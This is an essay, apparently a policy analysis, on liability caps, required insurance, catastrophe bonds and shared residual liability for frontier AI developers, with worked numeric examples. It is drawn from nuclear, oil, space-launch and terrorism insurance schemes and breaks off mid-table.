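The oil-spill cap shows that a limit on liability may matter little if the company is rich and badly at fault. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the operator of an offshore well pays the full cost of cleaning up a spill. As of 2010, its liability for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income, was capped at $75 million. A federal fund, financed mainly by a tax on oil, could then pay up to $1 billion for each spill.

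BP gave up the cap after the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster that year. It would probably have lost the cap anyway, because the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or to breaches of federal safety rules, and a judge later found BP grossly negligent. By 2018 BP put its total cost at about $65 billion, including the cleanup and penalties. A small driller would have lost the cap too, but it might have had only the required financial security to pay with, which was at most $150 million. Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, argues that both the oil and nuclear caps move risk from companies to nearby residents and taxpayers, but BP's wealth largely prevented that in this case.

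Under a 1988 law, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the amount of insurance for each space launch by estimating the largest loss the launch could plausibly cause to the public. It leaves out losses with less than a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The launch company must insure for the estimated amount, up to $500 million. The government promised, at no charge to the company, to ask Congress for money to cover the next $1.5 billion in claims, a sum that rises with inflation and is now roughly $4 billion. The launch company is liable for anything above that.

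The federal terrorism insurance programme protects insurers rather than the companies they insure. Insurers paid more than $30 billion after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and many then refused to cover terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which required insurers to offer terrorism coverage and promised federal help with large losses.

Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, an insurer first pays claims up to 20% of its yearly premiums for the types of insurance covered. The government pays 80% of the rest, as long as the industry's losses exceed $200 million. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and $100 million of the remaining $500 million, and the government would pay the other $400 million. Because the insurer pays a fifth of the claims above its initial share, it still has a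 reason to check its customers' security. Payments stop when total losses reach $100 billion in a year, and policyholders bear the rest.

The government charges no premium in advance. After most attacks, it would have to add a surcharge to commercial insurance bills to collect 140% of the amount it was required to recoup. After a very large attack, recovering part of the money would be optional, so taxpayers could bear the most when losses are largest.

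| Scheme | Who pays first | Who pays next | Who pays last | Is the state paid for its risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant's insurer | Owners of all large reactors | Victims, or taxpayers if Congress agrees | Hardly: a fee of at least $100 a year |
| California wildfires | The utility's insurance | A fund from utilities and customers | The utility | The state makes no promise to pay |
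| Offshore oil (2010 rules) | The operator | A federal fund | Victims, unless the cap lapses | Yes, through a tax on oil |
| Space launches | The company's insurer | The federal government | The launch company | No |
| Terrorism | Insurers | The government and insurers together | Policyholders | Only afterwards, through surcharges |

None of these governments charges a company according to how dangerous it is. Even the oil tax is the same per barrel for careful and careless companies. The schemes rely on regulators, private insurers and the companies' own losses to encourage safety.

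### How AI differs

Trout, Henson (2025) in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, and CSIS (2026) in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* all propose borrowing from Price-Anderson, the nuclear liability scheme, for AI. But AI lacks several features that make the nuclear scheme work.

Because a reactor stays in one place, engineers can count the people who live nearby, model where the wind would carry radiation and estimate the cost of moving everyone out. The launch regulator can make similar estimates along a rocket's path. An AI developer has no comparable area from which to calculate a plausible maximum loss, because its model can run in many data centres at once and serve customers all over the world, and a thief who copied it could run it anywhere.

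AI also has far more uses than a nuclear reactor. A reactor makes electricity, and the accident people mainly worry about is a release of radiation, which instruments can detect. A single AI model may write software, advise patients and help to run a factory. Lawmakers would have to decide which harms count as AI accidents, and whether a flaw that injures 10,000 customers over six months is one event or 10,000. If each injury counted as a separate event, a cap of $10 billion per event could have no effect.

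AI's variety of uses also makes it harder to put all the liability on one company. Nuclear law can do this because the owner controls the plant. After an AI disaster, the developer might share the blame with a business that adapted the model, a customer who ignored warnings and a criminal who misused it. If the law made only the developer pay, the others would have less reason to be careful.

Ordinary American insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson Act provides separate cover. For AI, insurers are adding exclusions before a comparable scheme exists, so a business could lose its existing cover and have no adequate replacement. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS, and the specialist policies that exist are small.

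Correlated failures are a bigger problem. An insurer can cover thousands of underground fuel tanks cheaply because they rarely leak at the same time. Many companies use the same few AI models, though, so one flaw could cause thousands of losses at once. CSIS compares this to terrorism or a pandemic. Heal and Kunreuther describe a survey of 463 actuaries, who calculate insurance prices. When the probability of a loss was uncertain, the typical actuary wanted five times the usual premium if losses were independent and ten times if they all happened together. AI losses are both hard to predict and likely to happen together. Nuclear losses can also be correlated. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, including those of the utilities that were supposed to help pay, but one reactor's accident doesn't physically damage the others.

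Electric utilities can also recover costs from their customers in a way that AI developers can't. Most households can't easily switch to another company's power lines, so California could make customers pay half of its wildfire fund. If an AI developer raised its prices to pay for a disaster, its customers could move to a competitor. A developer's equity is also a poor basis for a California-style limit, because no regulator sets its value and much of it could vanish after an accident.

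Finally, there are too few AI developers to split a large loss into small shares. The nuclear scheme raises about $15 billion by charging $158 million for each of 95 reactors. To match it, five leading AI developers would have to promise $3 billion each, which most of them could afford. But if one of the five caused damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina and went bankrupt, the other four would owe about $31 billion each. For a $1 trillion disaster, they would owe $250 billion each, which is more than Anthropic's total cash.

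## How large should a cap on AI liability be?

A cap changes a developer's decisions only if it is lower than what the developer could lose without one. Ramakrishnan gives an example that is useful for testing different caps. A developer faces a 2% risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three sets of precautions.

| Precautions | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
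| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million |

The comprehensive precautions are best for society because they cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million of expected harm. But Ramakrishnan's developer owns only $5 billion, so under strict liability it chooses the basic precautions. These cost it $60 million in total ($10 million plus 1% of $5 billion), compared with $75 million for the advanced ones and $205 million for the comprehensive ones.

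### A $10 billion cap and a $100 billion cap

Now suppose the developer has $50 billion in realisable assets and no other debts. The table shows what it would choose under strict liability with different caps.

| Rule | Most the developer could lose | Cheapest precautions for the developer | Victims collect after a disaster | Victims' expected unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $50 billion | Comprehensive | $50 billion | $150 million |
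| $10 billion cap | $10 billion | Advanced | $10 billion | $950 million |
| $100 billion cap | $50 billion | Comprehensive | $50 billion | $150 million |
| $100 billion cap and $50 billion of required cover | $50 billion, plus premiums | Comprehensive | $100 billion | $100 million |

Without a cap, the comprehensive precautions cost the developer $250 million in total and the advanced ones $300 million. The $10 billion cap reduces these totals to $210 million and $100 million, so the developer switches to the advanced precautions and the risk rises fivefold. The cap saves the developer $150 million and costs the victims $800 million. Any cap above $37.5 billion would not have changed the developer's choice.

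The $100 billion cap has no effect by itself because the developer runs out of money at $50 billion. Requiring it to insure the other $50 billion doubles what victims collect. The insurance doesn't make this developer safer, since it was already taking the best precautions. But Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer would choose the comprehensive precautions too if it had $45 billion of cover from an insurer that checked its precautions and set premiums that accurately reflected them.

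The order of payment also matters. If the insurance pays only after the developer's own assets run out, the developer could still lose everything it owns. Weil prefers this arrangement, according to Trout. If the insurer paid first, the developer would lose nothing in a disaster that caused less than $50 billion in damage, and only the insurer's oversight would keep the developer careful.

Even a cap above the developer's assets can reduce what victims receive if the developer has other creditors. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets owes victims $200 billion and suppliers $50 billion. Without a cap, the victims hold $200 billion of the $250 billion in claims and receive $40 billion. With a $100 billion cap, they hold $100 billion of the $150 billion in claims and receive about $33 billion, and the suppliers gain the difference. A statute could avoid this by limiting what victims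 receive in total rather than what they can claim in bankruptcy.

### Four ways to set the amount

A legislature could set the cap at a fixed sum, the amount insurers will cover, a multiple of the developer's assets or a share of its yearly revenue. The table applies each method to the $50 billion developer, which has yearly revenue of $40 billion, and to a start-up with $500 million in assets and $50 million in yearly revenue, assuming each causes a $200 billion disaster.

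| Method | Large developer's cap | Its victims collect | Start-up's cap | Its victims collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum of $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Amount insurers will cover ($500 million) | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Half of assets | $25 billion | $25 billion | $250 million | $250 million |
| Twice assets | $100 billion | $50 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
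| 10% of yearly revenue | $4 billion | $4 billion | $5 million | $5 million |

Companies can't lower a cap set at a fixed sum by rearranging their accounts, though they can still put a risky model in a subsidiary with too little money to pay it. The cap helps only developers that own more than that sum, since poorer ones would go bankrupt before reaching it. If the law also required everyone to hold $10 billion of cover, a start-up that couldn't afford it would have to close. A fixed sum can also go out of date quickly. A $20 billion cap would have equalled a third of Anthropic's market value in mid-2025 but little more than 1% of its value in November 2026.

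If a cap is set at what insurers will cover, the money exists when victims need it. But for AI catastrophes, that amount is small. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, and that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. With a $500 million cap, the large developer in Ramakrishnan's example would save money by taking none of the three sets of precautions. Developers would also have reason to welcome insurers' reluctance to sell more cover, because it would keep the cap low.

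A cap set as a multiple of assets adjusts to what each developer can pay, so it is easier on new entrants. It is also the easiest kind of cap to manipulate. If the cap is half of assets, a developer with $50 billion that moves $40 billion to a sister company cuts its cap from $25 billion to $5 billion. Assets can be a misleading measure even when nobody manipulates them. A developer that rents its chips would have a lower cap than one that owns the same number, and a developer that saved cash to pay for a disaster would raise its own cap.

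Turnover is harder to hide, and it usually rises with the number of people who use a model. But a developer can build a dangerous system before earning much revenue. Investors valued xAI at $80 billion in March 2025, when its latest reported annualized revenue was about $100 million, so a cap of 10% of turnover would have been about $10 million. A corporate group could also reduce its AI company's turnover by having it license the model to a sister company at a low price.

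Lawmakers could block most of these tricks by counting the whole corporate group and using its highest figure from the past few years. They would also need a minimum cap, or a developer could keep its liability low by running a risky project through a new company with few assets and no sales. A high minimum with required cover would keep out some honest start-ups. Trout suggests letting required cover rise with a developer's activity, which would make it more affordable for small companies but leave their victims with less compensation.

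### Trout's plan for "Critical AI Occurrences"

In 2024, Trout proposed a cap as part of a larger scheme modelled on nuclear law. It would apply to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and only after "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

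If a hospital group let an AI agent manage its electricity and the agent caused a regional blackout that did $60 billion of damage, Trout's plan would make the developer strictly liable, however careful it had been. The developer could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit their own losses. Trout justifies strict liability by arguing that developers can usually prevent such disasters at the lowest cost, and that they expose other people to far more risk than those people create.

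The developer would also be exclusively liable, so victims couldn't sue the hospital group or the cloud company that ran the model. This avoids a long dispute over who was to blame and makes insurers' losses more predictable. If one insurer had sold each of the three companies a $500 million policy, the blackout could cost it $1.5 billion under ordinary law but only $500 million under Trout's rule. The hospital group might take less care if victims couldn't sue it. But Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that exclusive liability typically determines only whom victims can sue. The developer could still try to recover money from the hospital group, for example under a contract.

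Finally, the law would cap liability well above what developers could be expected to pay themselves, and require them to carry insurance. Trout thinks the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. An insurance premium would make them pay for that risk every year, whatever they believed. Weil (2026) adds in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that under required insurance, insurers risk their own money on their assessments, while auditors chosen by developers have a conflict of interest.

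In 2025, Trout suggested requiring a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance. He would forbid them to buy it from a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because the largest companies would otherwise insure themselves and the money would stay within the group.

Trout makes two replies to the charge that a cap encourages risk-taking. First, insolvency already limits what a developer can lose, so a cap above that level, combined with required insurance, is an improvement. This is correct, but the improvement comes from the insurance. A developer with $50 billion of its own and $2 billion of insurance could pay at most $52 billion, whether the law set a $200 billion cap or none.

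Trout's second reply is that developers won't take much more care once their liability is high enough. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make them cut back their activity rather than make it safer. This is true in Ramakrishnan's example, because there are no better precautions to buy. But on the curve that fits Baker's results, doubling what a developer stands to lose always halves the remaining risk, provided the developer spends something on safety. Trout offers no evidence for the $200 billion figure. He also later wrote that competition has plausibly made developers too active, in which case it might be good if they cut back.

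The figure is also out of date. Anthropic may now have about $200 billion in cash, so a cap at that level would no longer be far more than any developer could pay.

### Would insurance cost too much without a cap?

Trout's main practical argument for a cap is that premiums would otherwise be prohibitive. The insurers that might cover AI catastrophes would charge about 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical cyberattack policy. At those rates, $200 billion of cover, if it were available, would cost $12 billion to $20 billion a year, or 18% to 29% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. The $2 billion of cover that Trout suggested in 2025 would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or less than 0.3% of that revenue.

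These prices are a good reason to limit the insurance developers must carry, but not to limit their liability. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss among six tests of whether a risk is insurable. An insurer can meet that test by writing a limit into the policy. If it sells $2 billion of cover, it pays at most $2 billion in damages, whether the developer owes $10 billion or $1 trillion. Car insurance works this way in most American states, where drivers must carry a minimum amount and remain liable for anything above it.

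A cap could still lower premiums a little, since huge claims are expensive to defend against. It could lower them a lot only if it were close to the policy limit, and a cap that low would greatly weaken a rich developer's incentive to be careful.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But a $200 billion disaster would be 12 times that size. Trout and colleagues think ordinary AI policies could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate, but consider losses above roughly $50 billion all but uninsurable in conventional private markets. Abraham and Sharkey's optimism is therefore reasonable for a $2 billion insurance requirement,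 but much less so for a $100 billion one.

### Benefits that developers don't capture

Another argument for a cap is that developers receive only part of the value they create. Suppose a model would create $10 billion in benefits, including $2 billion for its developer, and cause $3 billion in expected harm. Releasing it would leave society $7 billion better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $1 billion. If a cap reduced its expected payments to $1 billion, the developer would release the model.

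The same cap would encourage the release of a model that brought only $2.5 billion of benefits. The developer would still earn $2 billion and pay $1 billion, while society as a whole would lose $500 million. A cap rewards both models equally because it depends on the size of the damages, not on how useful the model is.

Ramakrishnan sees the benefits that go to people other than the developer as a reason to choose negligence over strict liability. Under negligence, a court can consider whether the benefits of releasing a model justified the risk. His example is an openly released model that helps some criminals attack computer systems but helps defenders more. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the attacks, and the help to defenders doesn't reduce what it owes. Negligence also handles this case better than a cap, as long as courts can judge the benefits, which are often uncertain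 when a model is released.

### Geistfeld's warning about insurance costs

Mark Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability can harm the people it is meant to protect. He is a law professor at New York University and the lead drafter of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. Many legal scholars favour strict liability because AI's decisions are so hard to explain that victims would struggle to prove negligence. Geistfeld replies that most victims already have insurance of their own, such as health insurance. Strict liability makes companies buy a second layer of insurance for many of the same injuries, and customers pay for it through higher prices.

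Suppose an AI product causes each customer an average of $100 a year in medical bills, which health insurance covers. Under strict liability, the developer insures against the same bills for $150, including legal costs, and adds this to the price. Even if the health insurers reclaim everything they pay and cut their premiums by $100, customers pay $50 more for the same protection. Strict liability would have to prevent more than a third of the injuries to leave customers better off. If health premiums didn't fall, customers would pay for both kinds of insurance.

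In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue defends liability without fault for physical injuries, partly because health insurers don't charge people more for using a risky AI product, so customers have little financial reason to choose a safer one. If the developer had to pay for the injuries, the product's price would reflect the danger. Logue would replace lawsuits over these injuries with fixed benefits, much as workers' compensation does. Fixed benefits limit the payment to each person but not the total. At $500,000 each, payments would total $5 billion for 10,000 victims and $500 billion for a million.

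Neither argument settles how large a cap should be for a catastrophe. Logue's scheme requires injuries to be separate enough to insure, and injuries in a disaster are not. Geistfeld's argument works best when the people at risk are also the customers who pay the higher price. In the blackout example, most victims would not have bought the product, so strict liability would protect them at little cost to themselves. His argument is a good reason for caution about everyday injuries but only weakly supports a low cap on catastrophes.

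### Who gains most from a cap

A cap below what a developer could pay makes its victims subsidise it, and the subsidy is largest for the most dangerous developers. Suppose two developers each own $50 billion and have a $10 billion cap. One has a 1% risk of causing a $200 billion disaster, and the other has a 0.1% risk. The cap would save either of them $40 billion after a disaster, so its expected value is $400 million to the first and $40 million to the second. The riskier developer could use the difference to undercut its safer rival. Trout and colleagues call the federal terrorism insurance programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

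Supporters of a cap can answer that bankruptcy already gives developers a free subsidy, and that it favours those with fewer assets. A developer with $5 billion and a 1% risk of causing the same $200 billion disaster leaves an expected $1.95 billion of harm unpaid. A $100 billion cap with $95 billion of required insurance would reduce this to $1 billion. But the reduction again comes from the insurance, not the cap, and nobody sells that much insurance.

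Charging developers for the cap would be better. Suppose the developer in Ramakrishnan's example had a $10 billion cap and also paid a fee equal to the expected harm above it. The fee would be $950 million with the advanced precautions and $190 million with the comprehensive ones, so the developer would choose the comprehensive ones. The fee has to depend on the precautions for this to work. Trout criticises the old federal fee for nuclear plants because it depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so an owner could lower it only by designing a less powerful reactor.

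If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to set a fee, the law could cap liability only for developers that take specified precautions, much as California requires electric utilities to hold valid safety certificates to qualify for its cap. Suppose the $50 billion developer keeps its $10 billion cap only if it takes the comprehensive precautions. Including expected liability, those precautions would cost it $210 million, while the advanced ones would cost $300 million because it would lose the cap. It would therefore choose the comprehensive precautions, and the cap would raise the victims' expected unpaid loss by only $40 million, compared with $800 million if the cap were unconditional.

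This rule combines strict liability up to the cap with something close to negligence above it. It would also help the people inside a company who argue for caution. Ramakrishnan notes that under negligence a company's top lawyer can tell its leaders that good safety practices offer some protection against insolvency, an argument the lawyer can't make under strict liability. But the rule works only if the law requires the right precautions. If advanced precautions were enough to keep the cap, the developer would take those instead, at a total cost of $100 million, and the risk would be five times as high.

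## Can insurers, investors and rival developers supply the missing money?

A law requiring AI developers to carry $50 billion of insurance would not help victims if no insurer sold that much. In 2026, many of the largest American insurers were preparing to cover less AI risk. Investors could supply some of the missing money by betting that no disaster will happen, and the law could make rival developers pay when one of them fails.

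### Exclusions and small policies

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they cover harm from it by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". Lyons recalls in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026) that insurers had the same problem with hacking twenty years ago and responded by excluding it from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber insurance. Conventional policies may hold more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to a study by Trout's employer that Rosanes describes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

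In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording most American liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and injuries such as defamation (Insurance Journal, 2026). Two others each remove part of that cover.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI in 2026, and that by April regulators had approved more than 80% of requests. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't require it to, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much cover businesses have already lost. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped to write the standard exclusion wording,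 told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted it.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer could refuse to pay if someone alleged that AI was involved, even if it wasn't. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

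These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they also matter when a developer can't pay. Suppose 1,000 factories use the same AI system to inspect their products, and each has a $5 million liability policy. If the system lets dangerous products through at every factory, the people injured could collect up to $5 billion from the factories' insurers, even if the developer is bankrupt. If every policy excluded the system, the insurers would pay them nothing.

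Specialist insurers offer far less than a catastrophe would require. Armilla AI (2026), which sells policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, raised its limit in January to $25 million per customer, with at most $5 million for each model. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. It would take 400 policies of that size to pay a $20 billion judgment. OpenAI has reportedly arranged more cover than this, but at most $300 million.

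### The three tests that generative AI fails

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine tests that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, a global insurers' group, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) concluded that generative AI fails three of them: the largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is too high, and customers know too much that insurers don't.

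The first failure occurs because many businesses rely on the same few models. The second makes it hard to set a premium. Air Canada had to pay C$812 because of its chatbot's mistake, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. If an insurer had 1,000 claims of $10,000 each, one more claim the size of Anthropic's would raise the average from $10,000 to about $1.5 million. Premiums based on the years before that claim would be far too low.

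The third failure is information asymmetry, which here means that insurers often can't tell which customers are risky. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025, most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Information asymmetry makes moral hazard harder to control. It also means the riskiest customers may be the keenest to buy. In a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance, Jia and colleagues found more demand among businesses that had already suffered severe AI failures.

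Under the other six tests, losses must be random and frequent enough to predict, premiums and policy limits must be acceptable, and the cover must be legal and consistent with public policy. Generative AI does better on these, and Jia and colleagues expect losses to become frequent enough to study within a few years. They call their ratings subjective. They also assessed ordinary business uses, so catastrophes that could bankrupt a developer would probably rate worse.

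Demand isn't the main obstacle, since more than 90% of the people surveyed saw a need for AI cover and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. But 10% more wouldn't buy much protection from a catastrophe. A business that now pays $100,000 a year in premiums would pay another $10,000. Insurers might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for catastrophe cover, so the extra $10,000 would buy only $100,000 to $167,000 of it.

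### Would insurance make developers safer?

Researchers disagree about whether insurers' inspections and conditions would outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

Cyber insurance gives little cause for optimism, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). For years, companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, so insurers had little data, and what they had went out of date as attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose so sharply that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

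Insurers also struggled to tell which customers were careful. They relied on long questionnaires that missed technical details, and worried that customers would leave if asked for more. They therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less.

Cyber insurers learned little about prevention even from paying claims. The lawyers they supplied sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards the customer had used, because people suing the customer could use that information. Leaving it out reduced the customer's liability without making the next attack less likely. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do much the same, especially because experts agree even less about which AI safeguards work. They are more hopeful about risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and common enough for insurers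 to study.

Trout replied in January with *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). He agrees that insurers sometimes put legal defense ahead of safety, and wants transparency laws and strict liability to correct this. Under strict liability, a developer gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness. But he thinks insurers have learned from their mistakes in insuring against hacking. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require certain protections. They could also test an AI model cheaply by trying to make it misbehave, which is much harder with a nuclear reactor.

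Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' estimate implies one incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. Trout finds that the insurers were roughly right. But this is one success with a technology that changed slowly, and an AI developer may replace its model several times before an insurer has finished studying the first one.

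His other main example is workers' compensation. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries regardless of fault in the 1910s, and between 1926 and 1945 injury rates fell by half as insurers' inspectors and engineers improved safety. But factory injuries were common, so inspectors could see which machines hurt people and which guards prevented injuries. An insurer of AI catastrophes might go decades without a claim and would have to learn from near misses instead. That is a good reason to require developers to report them, as Schwarcz and Wolff want.

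### Why the details of required cover matter

An insurer benefits only from preventing losses it would have to pay, so a small policy gives it little reason to prevent a large disaster. In Ramakrishnan's example, moving from basic to comprehensive precautions costs a developer $190 million and cuts the risk of a $200 billion disaster from 1% to 0.1%. An insurer that had sold the developer a $2 billion policy would expect to pay $18 million less in claims. Even if it passed the whole saving on through a lower premium, the discount would cover less than a tenth of the cost of the extra precautions.

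The insurer could instead refuse to sell the policy unless the developer took the precautions. This threat is weak if the developer can operate uninsured or buy from a less demanding insurer, but powerful if the law requires insurance and only one insurer sells it.

This helps to explain why Trout wants a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers he would require to carry insurance. They would have to insure only against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, since customers already punish companies for small product failures.

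The insurer would ideally be a mutual, a non-profit company that its customers own. Each developer would pay a premium based on its riskiness and level of activity, and none would control the board. The members would have reason to inspect one another, because their premiums would pay for any member's disaster. Trout suggests that if developers refused to form a mutual, the government could more or less force insurers to provide cover through a joint pool. He expects a pool to cost developers more than a mutual and to make their relations with insurers more hostile. In the nuclear industry, a pool of insurance companies covers harm to the public, and a mutual covers some of the plants' other losses.

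Trout's plan rules out captives, the subsidiaries through which companies insure themselves. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their technology risks since the 2010s, according to CSIS. A captive might keep money out of suppliers' reach, and it could buy reinsurance, but otherwise victims would gain nothing, because its money comes from the company it insures. A mutual would pool money from several developers. If five developers each paid in $400 million, it would hold $2 billion, including $1.6 billion from companies other than the one that caused the harm.

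Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about the insurance that exists today, which is voluntary and comes in small amounts from competing sellers. Trout's case depends on a kind of insurer that AI doesn't yet have, and his main model for it, nuclear insurance, worked alongside a strong safety regulator. A mutual could probably make developers somewhat safer, but relying on one instead of such a regulator would be risky. A mutual could also become too lenient, since the companies choosing its safety standards would also have to pay to meet them.

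### How a catastrophe bond would work

A catastrophe bond pays investors a high return in exchange for the risk of losing their money in a defined disaster. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose a version for AI in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). For a developer that wanted $100 million of cover, it would work like this:

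1. The developer sets up a separate company, which sells $100 million of bonds to investors and keeps the money in safe assets.
2. Every year, the developer pays the investors 10% to 14% of that amount, or $10 million to $14 million.
3. If no defined disaster happens before the bond ends, the investors get their $100 million back.
4. If one does, the company uses some or all of the $100 million to pay claims, and the investors lose that money.

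The investors' money is available before the disaster, whereas a rival developer only promises to pay afterwards. The contract should require that the money go directly to victims, so that the developer's suppliers can't claim a share.

Reti and Weil base the price on a guess that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year. Investors in other catastrophe bonds have typically demanded an extra return of two to five times their expected loss, and more for risks that are new or hard to model. Reti and Weil assume four to six times for AI, which adds 8% to 12% to the 2% expected loss.

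The bond's terms also have to define the disaster that triggers payment. The bond could pay when a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. It could pay after an event that instruments or records can confirm, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources without permission. This would be faster, but the bond would pay nothing if a terrorist used a model to design a biological weapon and the model never gained control of anything. Or it could pay when AI-related losses across the industry pass a set level. This avoids arguments about which developer was to blame, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

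Reti and Weil suggest combining these triggers. The bond could set money aside as soon as a specified technical failure occurred and release it once a court confirmed liability. Victims could be confident that the money existed, though they would still have to wait for the court.

### The safety surcharge and the size of the market

To encourage safety, Reti and Weil would make riskier developers pay investors more. Independent auditors would score each developer's safety practices on a Catastrophic Risk Index, and the score would determine a surcharge on its yearly payment. Reti and Weil point to METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already test AI models for dangerous abilities. However, nobody has yet combined such tests into an index investors could use.

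Suppose a poor score raised the annual payment on a $100 million bond from 10% to 14%. The developer could save $4 million a year by improving its score. In Ramakrishnan's example, the comprehensive precautions cost $150 million more than the advanced ones, so the saving would be far too small to change the developer's decision. Even with a $1 billion bond, the developer would save only $40 million a year. The audits might do more good than the surcharge, because investors would insist on seeing the results, and customers and regulators could use them too.

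Reti and Weil expect the market to start small. If five leading developers each paid about $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. They think regulation and growing confidence could increase this to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

Developers could easily afford to pay more. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $10 million about every 80 minutes. Five billion dollars of bonds would cost $500 million to $700 million a year, or $100 million to $140 million for each of the five developers. But covering a $125 billion loss, the size of Hurricane Katrina's, would cost $12.5 billion to $17.5 billion a year, and the sellers would have to find investors willing to risk losing the full $125 billion.

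One of the main attractions of hurricane bonds is that hurricanes rarely affect the stock market much. An AI disaster, however, would probably cause technology shares to fall just as holders of AI bonds lost their money, though investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. Reti and Weil argue that if AI bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean that investors didn't understand the trigger or trust the index.

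*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes similar bonds for AI systems already in use, and focuses on their unpredictable behaviour rather than on extreme catastrophes. Investors' returns would depend on how much harm a system could do and how predictably it behaves, whereas Reti and Weil's surcharge depends on a developer's safety practices.

Bonds that cover everyday failures might be easier to price, because investors would soon see how often they happen. But a large developer could usually pay for these failures itself, so the bonds would do less to supply the missing money. They could help most with small developers, because a much smaller claim would bankrupt them.

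### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes a rule he calls shared residual liability. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. American states already have a similar system for insurance companies. When one fails, its competitors contribute to a fund that pays its customers' claims.

Riskier developers would pay a larger share. Friedman suggests estimating each developer's risk from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects Americans' bank deposits, uses similar formulas to set each bank's payment.

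Suppose there are four developers, A, B, C and D. A causes a disaster with $200 billion of damage and has $50 billion in realisable assets, so the others must cover the remaining $150 billion. The formula assigns half of this to B, 30% to C and 20% to D. D can't pay its full share, so B and C divide what D still owes in proportion to their own shares.

| Developer | Realisable assets | First bill | Final payment | Assets left |
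|---|---|---|---|---|
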